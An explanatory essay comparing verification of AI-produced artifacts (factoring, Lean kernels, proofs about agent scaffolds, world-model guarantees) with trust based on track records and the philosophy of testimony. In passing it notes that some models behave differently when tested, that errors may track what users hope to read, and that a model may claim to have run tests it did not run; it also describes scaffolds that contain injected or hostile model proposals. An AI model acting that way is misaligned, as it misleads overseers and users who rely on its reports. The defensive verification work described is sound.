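# Verifying AI-produced work versus trusting the model that made it

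## The question and the terms it needs

Work produced by an AI system usually comes with a claim about it, for instance that a proof is correct or that a program does what the user asked for. People can accept the claim because the system is usually right, or because they have tested the work. The two methods often give the same answer, but they rely on different evidence and fail in different circumstances.

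Suppose a model's answer is that a certain 200-digit number is composite, which means it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. (15 is composite because it is 3 × 5, but 7 is not.) A reader can decide whether to trust the answer by finding out how often the model is right about numbers of that size. Or the reader can ask the model for two such factors and multiply them. If the product is the original number, the number is composite, even if the model is wrong about such numbers nine times out of ten or found these factors by luck.

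Finding factors takes far more work than multiplying them. In 2005 F. Bahr, M. Boehm, J. Franke and T. Kleinjung split RSA-200, a 200-digit number from a public list of factoring challenges, into two 100-digit primes. Their search took the equivalent of very roughly 75 years on a single processor of the time. Multiplying the two primes by the school method takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications plus additions, which a laptop can do almost instantly and a patient person could do on paper. The same holds when AI systems help with the search. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored a 260-digit number from the list, using software that AI coding agents helped him write and tune. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the job took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, which Lu valued at about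 $414,000. Anyone can check his factors by multiplying them, without reading the software.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In the factoring example |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | A fixed, finished thing that people can copy and examine | The file that holds the number and its two factors |
| Claim | What someone asserts of the artifact, in words a reader would use | "This number is composite" |
| Producer | The person or AI system that made the artifact | The model |
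| Reliability | The share of a producer's claims, over a stated range of tasks, that are true | How often the model is right about 200-digit numbers |
| Trust | Accepting a claim because of an estimate of the producer's reliability | "The model is usually right about these, so the number is composite" |
| Check | A procedure that takes an artifact and either accepts or rejects it | Multiplying the factors and comparing the product with the number |
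| Specification | The precise statement that a check actually tests | "Both factors are whole numbers greater than 1, and their product is this number" |
| Verification | Accepting a claim because the artifact passed a check whose error rate the reader knows without assuming anything about the producer | "The product matches, so the number is composite" |

An estimate of reliability means little unless the range of tasks is specified. Only about one in 460 whole numbers with 200 digits is prime, so a program that printed "composite" for every such number, without examining it, would be right about 99.8% of the time on numbers drawn at random but wrong on every prime. Someone who trusts a producer needs some reason to think that the current case resembles the cases used to make the estimate.

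Mathematicians depended on trust in this sense long before AI. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in the field: no researcher can personally verify every result that new work builds on, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

The specification needs the words "greater than 1" because without them a producer could submit 1 and the original number as factors of a prime. The product would match, so the check would accept the false claim that the prime is composite, despite correct arithmetic. This gap between specification and claim is easy to see and close for factoring, but much harder for most claims.

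A reader who verifies the answer still has to trust the computer to multiply correctly and whoever typed in the number to have copied it correctly. A check's trusted base is everything that must work for its verdict to be right, and the purpose of asking for factors is to remove the model from that base. Asking the model to review its own answer would not remove it. The review ends in a yes or a no, as a check does, but how often it errs depends on the model, so a reader who relies on it is still trusting the model.

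A failed multiplication proves much less than a successful one. It shows only that this pair is wrong, and the number may well be composite with other factors.

### An estimate before and after evidence

A probability can express how sure someone is of a claim, and it should change with the evidence. If a reader draws one number at random from 1,000 large numbers, half of them prime and half composite, the reader should put the chance that it is composite at 50% before learning anything else about it.

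Suppose a model calls 450 of the 500 composites "composite" and mistakenly calls 50 of the 500 primes "composite" too. Of its 500 "composite" answers, 450 are right, so a reader who gets that answer should raise their estimate that the number is composite from 50% to 90%. If the model had said "composite" for all 1,000 numbers, the estimate should have stayed at 50%, because the answer would have been the same whichever number the reader drew. Evidence for a claim is strong to the extent that it appears more often when the claim is true than when it is false.

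Two factors greater than 1 that multiply to the number are about as strong as evidence gets that it is composite, because no prime has such a pair. They rule out all 500 primes, so the estimate rises to almost 100%, leaving only the chance of a multiplication error. The mix of numbers in the pile hardly matters now, because even if only one were composite, a matching pair of factors would still identify it. A check's false-acceptance rate is the chance that it passes an artifact when the claim is false. Bayes' rule is the general form of the counting above.

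### Claims that are harder to check

Factoring is an unusually favourable case for verification because the claim has an exact meaning and the evidence for it fits on half a page. The following things that a model might say are harder to verify.

The claim "this program has no security flaw" covers everything an attacker could ever try, so no single input can prove it. The opposite claim is much like factoring, because someone who says the program has a flaw can supply the input that breaks it, and a reader can run that input to check. A mathematical proof can cover all possible inputs at once, but only for a property that someone has written down. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, gives a toy program that decides on a request for access by going through a list of "allow" and "deny" decisions. The notes prove that a single "deny" anywhere in a list of any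 length always leads to a refusal. This guarantee is real but narrow, because an attacker who can edit the list, or who has stolen an administrator's password, does not violate it.

Suppose a model's report includes the claim "This drug target is promising." A drug target is a molecule in the body, often a protein, on which a medicine might act. "Promising" has no agreed threshold. A reader can recompute the report's statistics and catch mistakes there, but finding out whether a drug against the target helps anyone requires experiments in cells and trials in patients, which may take years and still give an unclear answer.

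When a model says "I ran the tests," it is making a claim about what it did, and the program it hands over may be identical whether or not the tests ran. A log of the test run helps only if the model could not have written the log without running them. In practice, a reader will often do better to check a different claim, that the program passes the tests now, by running them again. That is probably what mattered to the reader, though a pass would not show that the model had run them.

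### Proof assistants and their kernels

People have gone furthest in mathematics in making long, difficult claims checkable in the way that factors are. They use proof assistants, software in which an author writes a proof in a language exact enough for a program to check every step. Lean is the proof assistant that appears most often in work with AI. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026), and mathematicians later adopted it. Their shared library, Mathlib, held more than 266,000 theorems by March 2026.

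A theorem in Lean can be very short. This one comes from the notes by Freer and Subramanian:

```
theorem and_swap_term (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The letters p and q stand for any two statements, and ∧ means "and". The top line states the theorem that, given a proof h of "p and q", there is a proof of "q and p". The bottom line is the proof, in which `h.right` is the part of h that proves q, `h.left` is the part that proves p, and `And.intro` joins them in that order into a proof of both. Lean checks the theorem by working out what the bottom line proves and comparing it with the top line. If `h.left` came before `h.right`, the bottom line would prove "p and q" instead, and Lean would reject the proof, though a human reader might well miss the error.

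The part of a proof assistant that makes this final comparison is called the kernel. The Lean manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks finished proofs. Lean also has a lot of machinery for finding proofs, including programs called tactics that build them automatically. An AI system that writes proofs plays the same role as the tactics. All of this machinery may be complicated and full of mistakes, because the kernel still checks whatever it produces. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's standard kernel at about 8,000 lines of code and summarize the design as a small trusted checker paired with potentially untrusted search.

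Because the kernel is small, people can also read its 8,000 lines, write their own version, and run proofs through that too. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for those who want to try, warns that writing one takes more than an afternoon but says a capable amateur can do it. The manual of the Rocq Prover, another proof assistant, describes the same separation that Lean makes between a small kernel and the tools around it.

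A proof in Lean can work like the factoring example. In the same MIT notes, a number n is odd if there is some k for which n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, the proof supplies k = 1, and Lean only has to confirm that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. A proof that a 200-digit number is composite could take the same form, with two factors in place of k. Most theorems need a long chain of reasoning instead of a single number, but any person or program can still search for the proof, and Lean checks it mechanically.

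A kernel checks only whether a proof establishes its formal statement. It does not check whether that statement means what its author intended, and the Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs tells users to keep the two questions separate. The chapter also distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user, and it places AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious class. This classification guides which precautions to take and does not depend on whether any particular model means to deceive. A kernel also does not assess whether a theorem was worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but of no interest to a journal.

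### Why the question is pressing

AI systems now deliver proofs and programs too long for anyone to read. In February 2026, a project to produce a formal proof about sphere packing accepted an AI-generated contribution of more than 50,000 lines. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude and released that November has about 17 million lines, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. Some mathematicians already wait for software to check their proofs before releasing them. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster released three results with proofs verified by the proof checker Lean but held back another, on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, because Lean had not finished checking it, as Computational Complexity reports.

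The first question is whether a reader can establish a claim without assuming that its producer is reliable, and if so, for which kinds of claim and with what evidence. The second is which approach, checking the work or trusting the model, will still work as models improve. People have more reason to trust a more reliable model, but they also have longer and stranger work to check, and its mistakes may be harder to see.

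## Predicting what an agent will do, and checking one thing it made

A reader who multiplies two factors supplied by a model can verify the claim that one number is composite. That claim is fixed and was already true or false when the reader received it. The reader still doesn't know whether the model will be right about the next number, because that requires predicting outputs that don't exist yet, on inputs nobody has chosen yet.

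Let M(x) be the output of a model M for an input x. A typical prediction is "M(x) will be right for at least 99% of the inputs x that users send." A verification has the form "R(a) holds," where a is the artifact and R is the specification, and contains no reference to M.

Predictions matter most for agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending payments or editing files, often without a person approving each step. Someone who gives an agent access to their email wants to know what it will do next week, but they can't check actions it hasn't taken yet.

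### What a clean record supports

The usual evidence for a prediction is a track record. Suppose a model has completed n tasks without a failure, and suppose that each task was an independent trial with the same unknown chance p of failing. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

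The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that a model with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials. Claiming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and claiming one below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the 1 in 1,000 claim takes about 4,700 trials in total.

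A different formula gives the chance that the next trial succeeds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put it at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n trials, for an observer who starts with no opinion about p. They were considering a software development method that had worked on every project so far. If it had worked on all ten projects, the observer should still give the eleventh about an 8% chance of failing.

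Three million trials may be feasible for an AI model, because people can run many copies at once. But someone also has to check whether each answer was right, and at a minute per answer that would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A program can sometimes do the checking, but if it works without an answer key, a reader could run it on the one answer they care about and would not need the track record.

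### Very low failure rates

Aviation engineers encountered the limits of testing decades ago. The requirement they quoted most often for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even if a system just met that requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to an estimate that Littlewood and Strigini cite.

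To see what testing could contribute, Littlewood and Strigini assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of surviving a million. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours must first watch a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. Someone already confident in the program could do less testing, but nearly all of their final confidence would come from before the testing.

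Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years for one copy to fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

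Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli looked at a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. The common bugs appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

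Engineers also hoped to support their reliability estimates by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli's earlier paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), explains why this does not make the estimates trustworthy. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if the teams made similar mistakes, the two might actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure, so the engineers would not discover that the system was about a thousand times less reliable than they thought.

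Regulators have responded by not relying on such numbers. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British guidelines for nuclear plants did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure. Any further safety had to come from elsewhere, such as a separate shutdown mechanism.

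### Which past cases count

Butler and Finelli note that a program either meets its specification or does not, and that its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. A failure rate therefore describes a program together with the inputs it receives. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly between sites even though the software is the same.

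Using a model's test record to predict its future behavior assumes that the test inputs are representative of future ones. This assumption fails badly when an attacker chooses the inputs, because a model that goes wrong on one prompt in a million will go wrong every time for someone who has found that prompt. The assumption can also fail because some models behave differently when they are being tested.

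Even without an attacker, someone has to choose which past cases to count. Suppose a model has completed 3,000 coding tasks without an error, and a bank wants it to change payment code written in an old programming language.

| Past cases that count | Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All coding tasks | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Tasks in the same language | 400 | 0.75% |
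| Changes to payment code in that language | 12 | 22% |

All three rows describe the same model and the same failure-free record. The narrowest group is most like the new task but has too few cases to support a strong conclusion, while the widest has plenty of cases that may be irrelevant. The 3/n rule doesn't show which row the bank should use. Littlewood and Strigini thought a convincing answer would need a measure of how similar two software products are, and reported that none existed. For instance, they asked whether experience building an automatic landing system should count towards building electronic flight controls.

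A developer who retrains a model to fix one fault may introduce another, so the old version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one. A rough bound on how often the model fails is good enough for many everyday uses, where an occasional wrong answer does little harm, but it is much less useful when one failure would be a disaster.

### A program and all its future runs

The claim that a program is correct covers every run it will ever make, on inputs that nobody has chosen. A proof can cover all of those inputs without anyone having to predict which will turn up, because the fixed text of an ordinary program already determines what it should output for each one.

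For example, suppose the toy access program from the introduction reads a list of decisions from the front and refuses the request as soon as it meets a "deny." We can prove that a "deny" anywhere in the list leads to a refusal. An empty list contains no "deny," so the claim holds. In a longer list, if the first item is "deny," the program refuses at once. Otherwise it moves on to the rest of the list, which is one item shorter, and the claim already holds for shorter lists. The proof therefore covers lists of every length. A million clean tests on random lists would have given an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in a million, and only for lists like the ones tested.

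Proofs over all inputs can also find failures that very large tests miss. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes the Formal Context Protocol, a system that checks AI-written work against the request that prompted it. One task was a function that hides most of the digits of a payment card number. Shashank ran several versions of the function on 131,613 inputs, then used a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions) to look for any input that broke a rule. The solver found failures that the tests had missed. One version accepted a card number that started with a line-break character, and another accepted superscript digits.

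A proof guarantees only what it states. In the same study, three versions of a gift-card program passed a proof that covered every sequence of up to ten calls. All three broke a rule after the tenth call, one of them not until call 4,155, so the proof was correct but didn't cover the failures.

The claim that a service will not fail tomorrow is still a prediction, even if someone has proved its program correct, because the machine may lose power or have faulty memory. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world.

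Both kinds of claim apply to AI systems that write proofs. In the system described in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent writes a proof about a program, and the kernel of Coq (now called Rocq) checks it. After each rejection, the agent uses the error message to try again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The agent's track record helps predict whether it will succeed at the next proof, but doesn't affect whether a proof the kernel has accepted is valid.

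### The weights of a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and determine how the model responds. They are stored in a file, so they are an artifact too, and people can verify some claims about them.

The simplest thing to check about a model is its identity. A cryptographic hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under the standard methods. If an auditor publishes the hash of the weights they tested, a customer can compare it with the hash of their own copy to find out whether the weights are the same. Someone with the weights and the test questions can also check a reported score by rerunning the test with the same settings. These checks establish which model it is and what it did on those questions.

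For a small network, people can also prove a limit on its outputs over a whole range of inputs. For example, suppose a toy network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It computes h = max(0, 2a − b) and then outputs 3h + 1. Since 2a − b must lie between −1 and 2, h lies between 0 and 2, and the output lies between 1 and 7 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. Researchers have used more refined versions of this calculation to show that small changes to an image cannot alter how certain networks classify it.

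The method gets less precise as networks grow. If a network makes two copies of a and subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0. Tracking the ranges separately shows only that the output lies between −1 and 1, because the calculation treats the copies as unrelated. Over many layers, this imprecision can build up until the bound is useless. Methods that track how values are related give tighter bounds but need much more computing.

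Claims such as "this model gives good medical advice" or "this model will not help anyone build a weapon" are still predictions. Nobody has found a short reason in a large model's weights why such a claim must be true. The access program's text does contain a short reason why a "deny" always wins. That program also has infinitely many possible inputs, so the number of possible prompts is not the basic obstacle. Nobody has written a formula for good medical advice either, so a prover would have no statement to prove.

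Some limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verifier works within a fixed formal system, and that some individual cases contain too much information for that system to certify. If so, a sound verifier will sometimes give no answer, but the answers it does give can still be trusted.

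### A fixed program around an agent

An agent's next action depends on its model, but people can do more than predict it. The model usually proposes a call to a tool, such as one that refunds an order. An ordinary program around the model, often called a scaffold, then determines whether to carry out the call. The scaffold is fixed and can be quite short, so people can prove things about it.

Shashank did this for an agent that handles returns for an online store. The proof treats the model's proposal as a completely free choice, so it has to hold for every proposal that any model could make, including one that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. The method sorts each of the store's rules into one of three classes:

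- **Enforced:** the rule holds whatever the model proposes.
- **Delegated:** the scaffold does not guarantee the rule, but the rule holds for as long as the model's own proposals comply with it.
- **Broken:** the rule can fail even when the model's proposals comply.

Shashank could check nine of the store's eleven rules this way. One scaffold was a guarded 91-line program, and the other was a plain loop that ran whatever the model proposed.

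| Scaffold | Enforced | Delegated | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded program | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain loop | 0 | 9 | 0 |

No program could have kept the rule that the agent broke. The store wanted the agent to hand customers over to a human as soon as they pressed a button, and also to ask whether they needed anything else before ending the conversation. With the plain loop, every checkable rule depended on the model, and the solver's first attack was a $406 refund in the opening turn.

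Three Claude models then played the returns agent in 18 runs. The models proposed nothing forbidden, so the guarded program had nothing to block. By the 3/n rule, those runs alone could not rule out a failure rate of about 17%. How often the model misbehaves does not matter for the eight enforced rules. Ordinary runs also miss many flaws in the guard itself. Shashank planted eight bugs in the guarded program, and six had no visible effect as long as the model followed the rules.

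Some of the agent's behavior still depends on the model, even with the guarded program. If the store's rule on refunds above $150 means only that the agent must not pay them, the program enforces it by blocking the payment. If the agent must also pass the customer to a human, the rule becomes delegated, because the program relies on the model to propose the handover. Tone and helpfulness also depend on the model, since nobody turned them into formal rules. The study covers a single small agent. Shashank tested the translation from the program to its logical form on 6,000 random turns but did not prove it correct.

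The same approach could protect more than refunds. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes proving that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that limits on data leaving those systems hold. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further and requires the agent to prove that each call keeps the agreed contract before the call can run. Nobody has to verify the agent's strategy, which can change at any time, because the check applies to one proposed call at a time. The guarantee covers only the effects included in the tool's formal model, so someone still has to get that model right.

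### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee might be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Either guarantee holds "with respect to the world model."

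Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and can detect a stationary obstacle 1.5 metres ahead. In the world model, the robot can always slow down by at least 2 metres per second every second. It therefore needs at most 1 metre to stop, which proves that it will not hit the obstacle. On an oily floor, the robot might brake only half as hard and need 2 metres, so it would hit the obstacle even though the proof contains no error.

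Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover the effects that matter for the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. It does not have to be complete. The engineers could assume braking of only 0.5 metres per second every second, which would cover the oily floor. To get this stronger guarantee, they would have to lower the robot's speed limit to about 1.2 metres per second.

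Critics reply that this only moves the problem. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that advocates of formal verification must now convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time working out directly which threats concern them. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules, and that even with the rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about a particular situation.

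Supporters can answer that people can examine and improve a world model, which is hard to do with the reasons behind a large model's behaviour. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which systems learn world models with measurable error. That helps, but measuring error on past observations again raises the questions of how many cases there were and whether the future will resemble them. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, Yu (2026) also warns that a system that predicts accurately can still act unsafely because of faults elsewhere, such as in how it evaluates or carries out plans.

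The objection is right that the world model joins the trusted base, but how much this matters depends on the world being modeled. The returns agent acts mostly through the store's own software, where a refund is whatever the payment system records and people can write down fairly exactly what each call does. For the warehouse robot, someone has to measure the floor and keep the measurements up to date. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a line of research and says they remain challenging to construct, though it adds that guarantees can apply to only some parts of a system. An agent that designs new drugs would need a model of how an unfamiliar molecule acts in the human body, and nobody has one accurate enough to support a proof that the drug is safe.

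## Accepting a claim on a source's word

Few people who use an AI model have compiled its track record themselves. They have read that it scores well on tests, or colleagues have told them that it is good at statistics, so their trust depends on other people's word. Philosophers call this testimony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines as a speaker's assertion of a statement to a hearer or audience. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what a hearer needs to know about a speaker before believing them. A model's answers raise the same question, and the newer question of whether a machine counts as a speaker at all.

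### Hume, Reid and Coady

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), treated testimony like any other evidence. People learn that witnesses are usually right by comparing reports with the facts, just as they learn that smoke means fire by seeing the two together. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. But Hume held that hearers have no reason to believe a report without evidence that the witness is reliable.

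Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), thought that hearers may believe what they are told by default. He argued that people naturally tend to tell the truth, and to believe what others tell them until they have a reason to doubt it. A small child could not meet Hume's demand to compare reports with the facts, because that requires understanding the reports, and children learn what words mean by believing the people who teach them.

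Suppose a stranger tells a visitor to turn left for the station. On Hume's view, the visitor should believe this because strangers' directions have usually worked before, while on Reid's, it is enough that nothing suggests the stranger is wrong. The two views give different advice when the hearer has no relevant experience, as with a new kind of AI model on the day of its release. Hume would have the user wait for test results. Reid's rule lets a hearer believe a source that has no track record, but it rests on a human tendency to tell the truth, and anyone who has seen earlier models make confident mistakes already has a reason to doubt a new one.

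C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992) that nobody has enough first-hand evidence to meet Hume's demand. Most people believe that blood circulates and that world maps are roughly accurate, but few have checked either for themselves. Appealing to humanity's shared experience would be circular, because each person learns about that experience from other people's reports. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is an irreducible source of knowledge, much like perception or memory.

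Hume's standard would require a great deal of checking. By the 3/n rule, showing that a source is wrong less than 1% of the time takes about 300 first-hand checks without an error. Someone who relies on 50 kinds of source would need about 15,000 checks and could not use a reference book for any of them. Published test scores do not avoid the problem, because a reader who cites a model's score is trusting the people who ran the test and those who wrote the answer key.

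A weaker version of Hume's view survives, in which a hearer can ask for evidence about this speaker on this subject while taking a great deal else on trust. But even good evidence about a speaker may not settle a particular claim. *In the Margins* (Longworth 2015) uses the example of a note that Pierre de Fermat wrote in a book around 1637. Fermat claimed that no cube is the sum of two cubes, and likewise for all higher powers, and that he had a marvellous proof which the margin was too small to hold. He also believed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime. His reputation supported both claims equally, but only the one about powers is true. Mathematicians did not prove it until the 1990s. Leonhard Euler refuted the claim about primes in 1732 by showing that 4,294,967,297, which the formula gives for n = 5, is 641 × 6,700,417.

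### Hardwig's argument

Coady's examples are mostly everyday beliefs. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig found that scientists rely on other people in the same way, though one might expect experts to have seen the evidence themselves.

His main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five regional groups then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to the theory that the result might require.

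Hardwig's argument is that the following four statements conflict, although each looks reasonable:

1. No single person has all the evidence for a result like this one.
2. A person who knows something must have the evidence for it.
3. Only individual people know things.
4. Scientists know results like this one.

If knowing a result requires having the evidence for it, nobody on the team knows it, because nobody has enough of the evidence. If only individuals can know things, the team doesn't know it either. Hardwig found giving up the fourth statement unattractive because so much research depends on cooperation. He left readers to choose whether to give up the second or the third. Either people can know something "vicariously," because they know that someone else has the evidence, or the community knows the result although none of its members does.

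In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig asked what entitles scientists to rely on each other. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) reconstructs his answer. A good colleague has to be truthful, competent and conscientious, but scientists often cannot tell whether someone in another speciality is. Self-interest does not guarantee honesty, because cheats too often get away with it, and scientific institutions' safeguards do not reliably catch them. Hardwig concluded that scientists have to trust each other, including each other's character.

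### Replies to Hardwig

In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) rejects the claim that people who rely on experts have no evidence. A competent expert's word meets the introduction's standard for evidence, because the expert is more likely to assert something if it is true. Each physicist therefore has evidence for the whole result, some first-hand and the rest from colleagues, so the four statements no longer conflict.

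Hardwig had already argued that learning about an expert's evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim. It doesn't add to the total evidence that exists, but the person who learns about it does have more evidence than before. His fallback position, that a layperson's reasons depend on the expert's reasons whatever we call them, is harder to dismiss. If the expert misread the photographs, everyone who relied on that reading has also lost their support for the claim.

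Kappel points out that one of Hardwig's principles, that Ann knows something if she knows that Bob knows it, needs no special defence. Nobody can know a falsehood, so Ann can work out that what Bob knows is true, and this explanation does not involve trust. It is harder to explain how members of a team can learn from colleagues when they have not established that those colleagues did their parts properly. Kappel argues that Ann can still learn something from Bob if he is in fact competent and sincere, her way of choosing whom to believe tends to pick out such people, and she would stop believing him if she met strong evidence against him. Institutions can do much of this choosing for her.

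Kappel cites other critics, Jonathan Adler and Alvin Goldman, who think that scientists have more evidence about each other than Hardwig allowed. Rolin's *Trust in Science* considers whether this evidence should be about a colleague's character or the field's social practices. *Moral trust & scientific collaboration* defends a role for character, arguing that scientists rely on their colleagues' self-interest but also trust them to have moral motives.

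*Trust, conflict and performance in scientific collaborations* (2001) examined 53 collaborations in physics and related sciences and found no relationship between trust and performance, although teams with more trust had less conflict. This does not refute Hardwig, because performing well is not the same as getting true results. But it suggests that we should not assume a team's results are good because its members trust each other.

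Hardwig's first statement, that nobody has all the evidence, bears most directly on AI-produced work. Part of the difficulty in his example is just the amount of labour, since one person with copies of the photographs and several lifetimes could measure all 300,000 events again. But a reader could never confirm from the photographs alone that the beam had the stated energy when the team took them, and would need someone who was there to vouch for it.

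### Speakers and instruments

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in, he would have disappointed his neighbours but not betrayed them. Trust in Baier's sense leaves a person open to betrayal. Accepting a claim because its producer is usually right requires only reliance, so trust as the introduction defines it can apply to a machine whether or not a machine can betray anyone.

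A thermometer asserts nothing, so its reading is not testimony, and people justify believing it by calibrating the thermometer against known temperatures. A language model is harder to classify. Its output comes in sentences, and a user can question it like a witness. But a human witness takes responsibility for what they say, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to do so.

Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, argues that AI systems whose steps nobody can follow are a problem for the picture of science that grew out of Hardwig's work. In that picture, science depends on networks of trust between people. When part of the work comes from such a system, the network has a gap, because the system is not an agent that colleagues can trust and its users cannot explain its steps.

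Whether a model counts as an instrument matters less to someone judging its answers than whether its past performance is a good guide. Unlike a thermometer's errors, a model's errors can depend on what the user hopes to read and on whether someone is testing it at the time. Anyone who treats a model as an instrument therefore has to test for both influences.

### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) justify belief in a computer's results without treating the computer as a speaker. They focus mainly on simulations, which may involve too many steps for a person to follow. They call a process epistemically opaque to someone who cannot access and survey every step of its justification. A short program that prints "hello world" need not be opaque to a person who understands the hardware, but most scientific computing is opaque to everyone.

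Their account, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Researchers can therefore be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman did not require the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want reasons, and they suggest four places to find them:

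- **Verification and validation:** testing whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match observations. (This is a different use of "verification" from the one in the introduction.)
- **Robustness analysis:** seeing whether models with different structures give the same result.
- **History:** the record of earlier successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of people who know the field, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself.

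Durán has since extended the account from simulations to a wider range of algorithms, as an alternative to making their inner workings transparent. Some parts of it fit language models better than others. Developers can validate a model on questions with known answers and point to its history. But a physics simulation approximates known equations, and nobody has written such equations for the correct answer to an arbitrary question. Agreement between several models helps only to the extent that they do not make the same mistakes.

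Paul Humphreys objects to reliabilism because a process can be reliable on average and still make rare errors with serious consequences. Suppose police use a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect, but one day it picks out an innocent person. Humphreys thinks this error could be a reason to stop calling the program reliable. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection. But even if the program still counts as reliable, a court cannot tell from its average accuracy whether this suspect is an exception.

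The program from the introduction that prints "composite" for every 200-digit number is a harder case for the simple version of the theory. It counts as reliable for numbers drawn at random, but someone who already knew how rare primes are would learn nothing from its answers. A high rate of true answers can justify a belief even if the process provides no evidence about the particular case.

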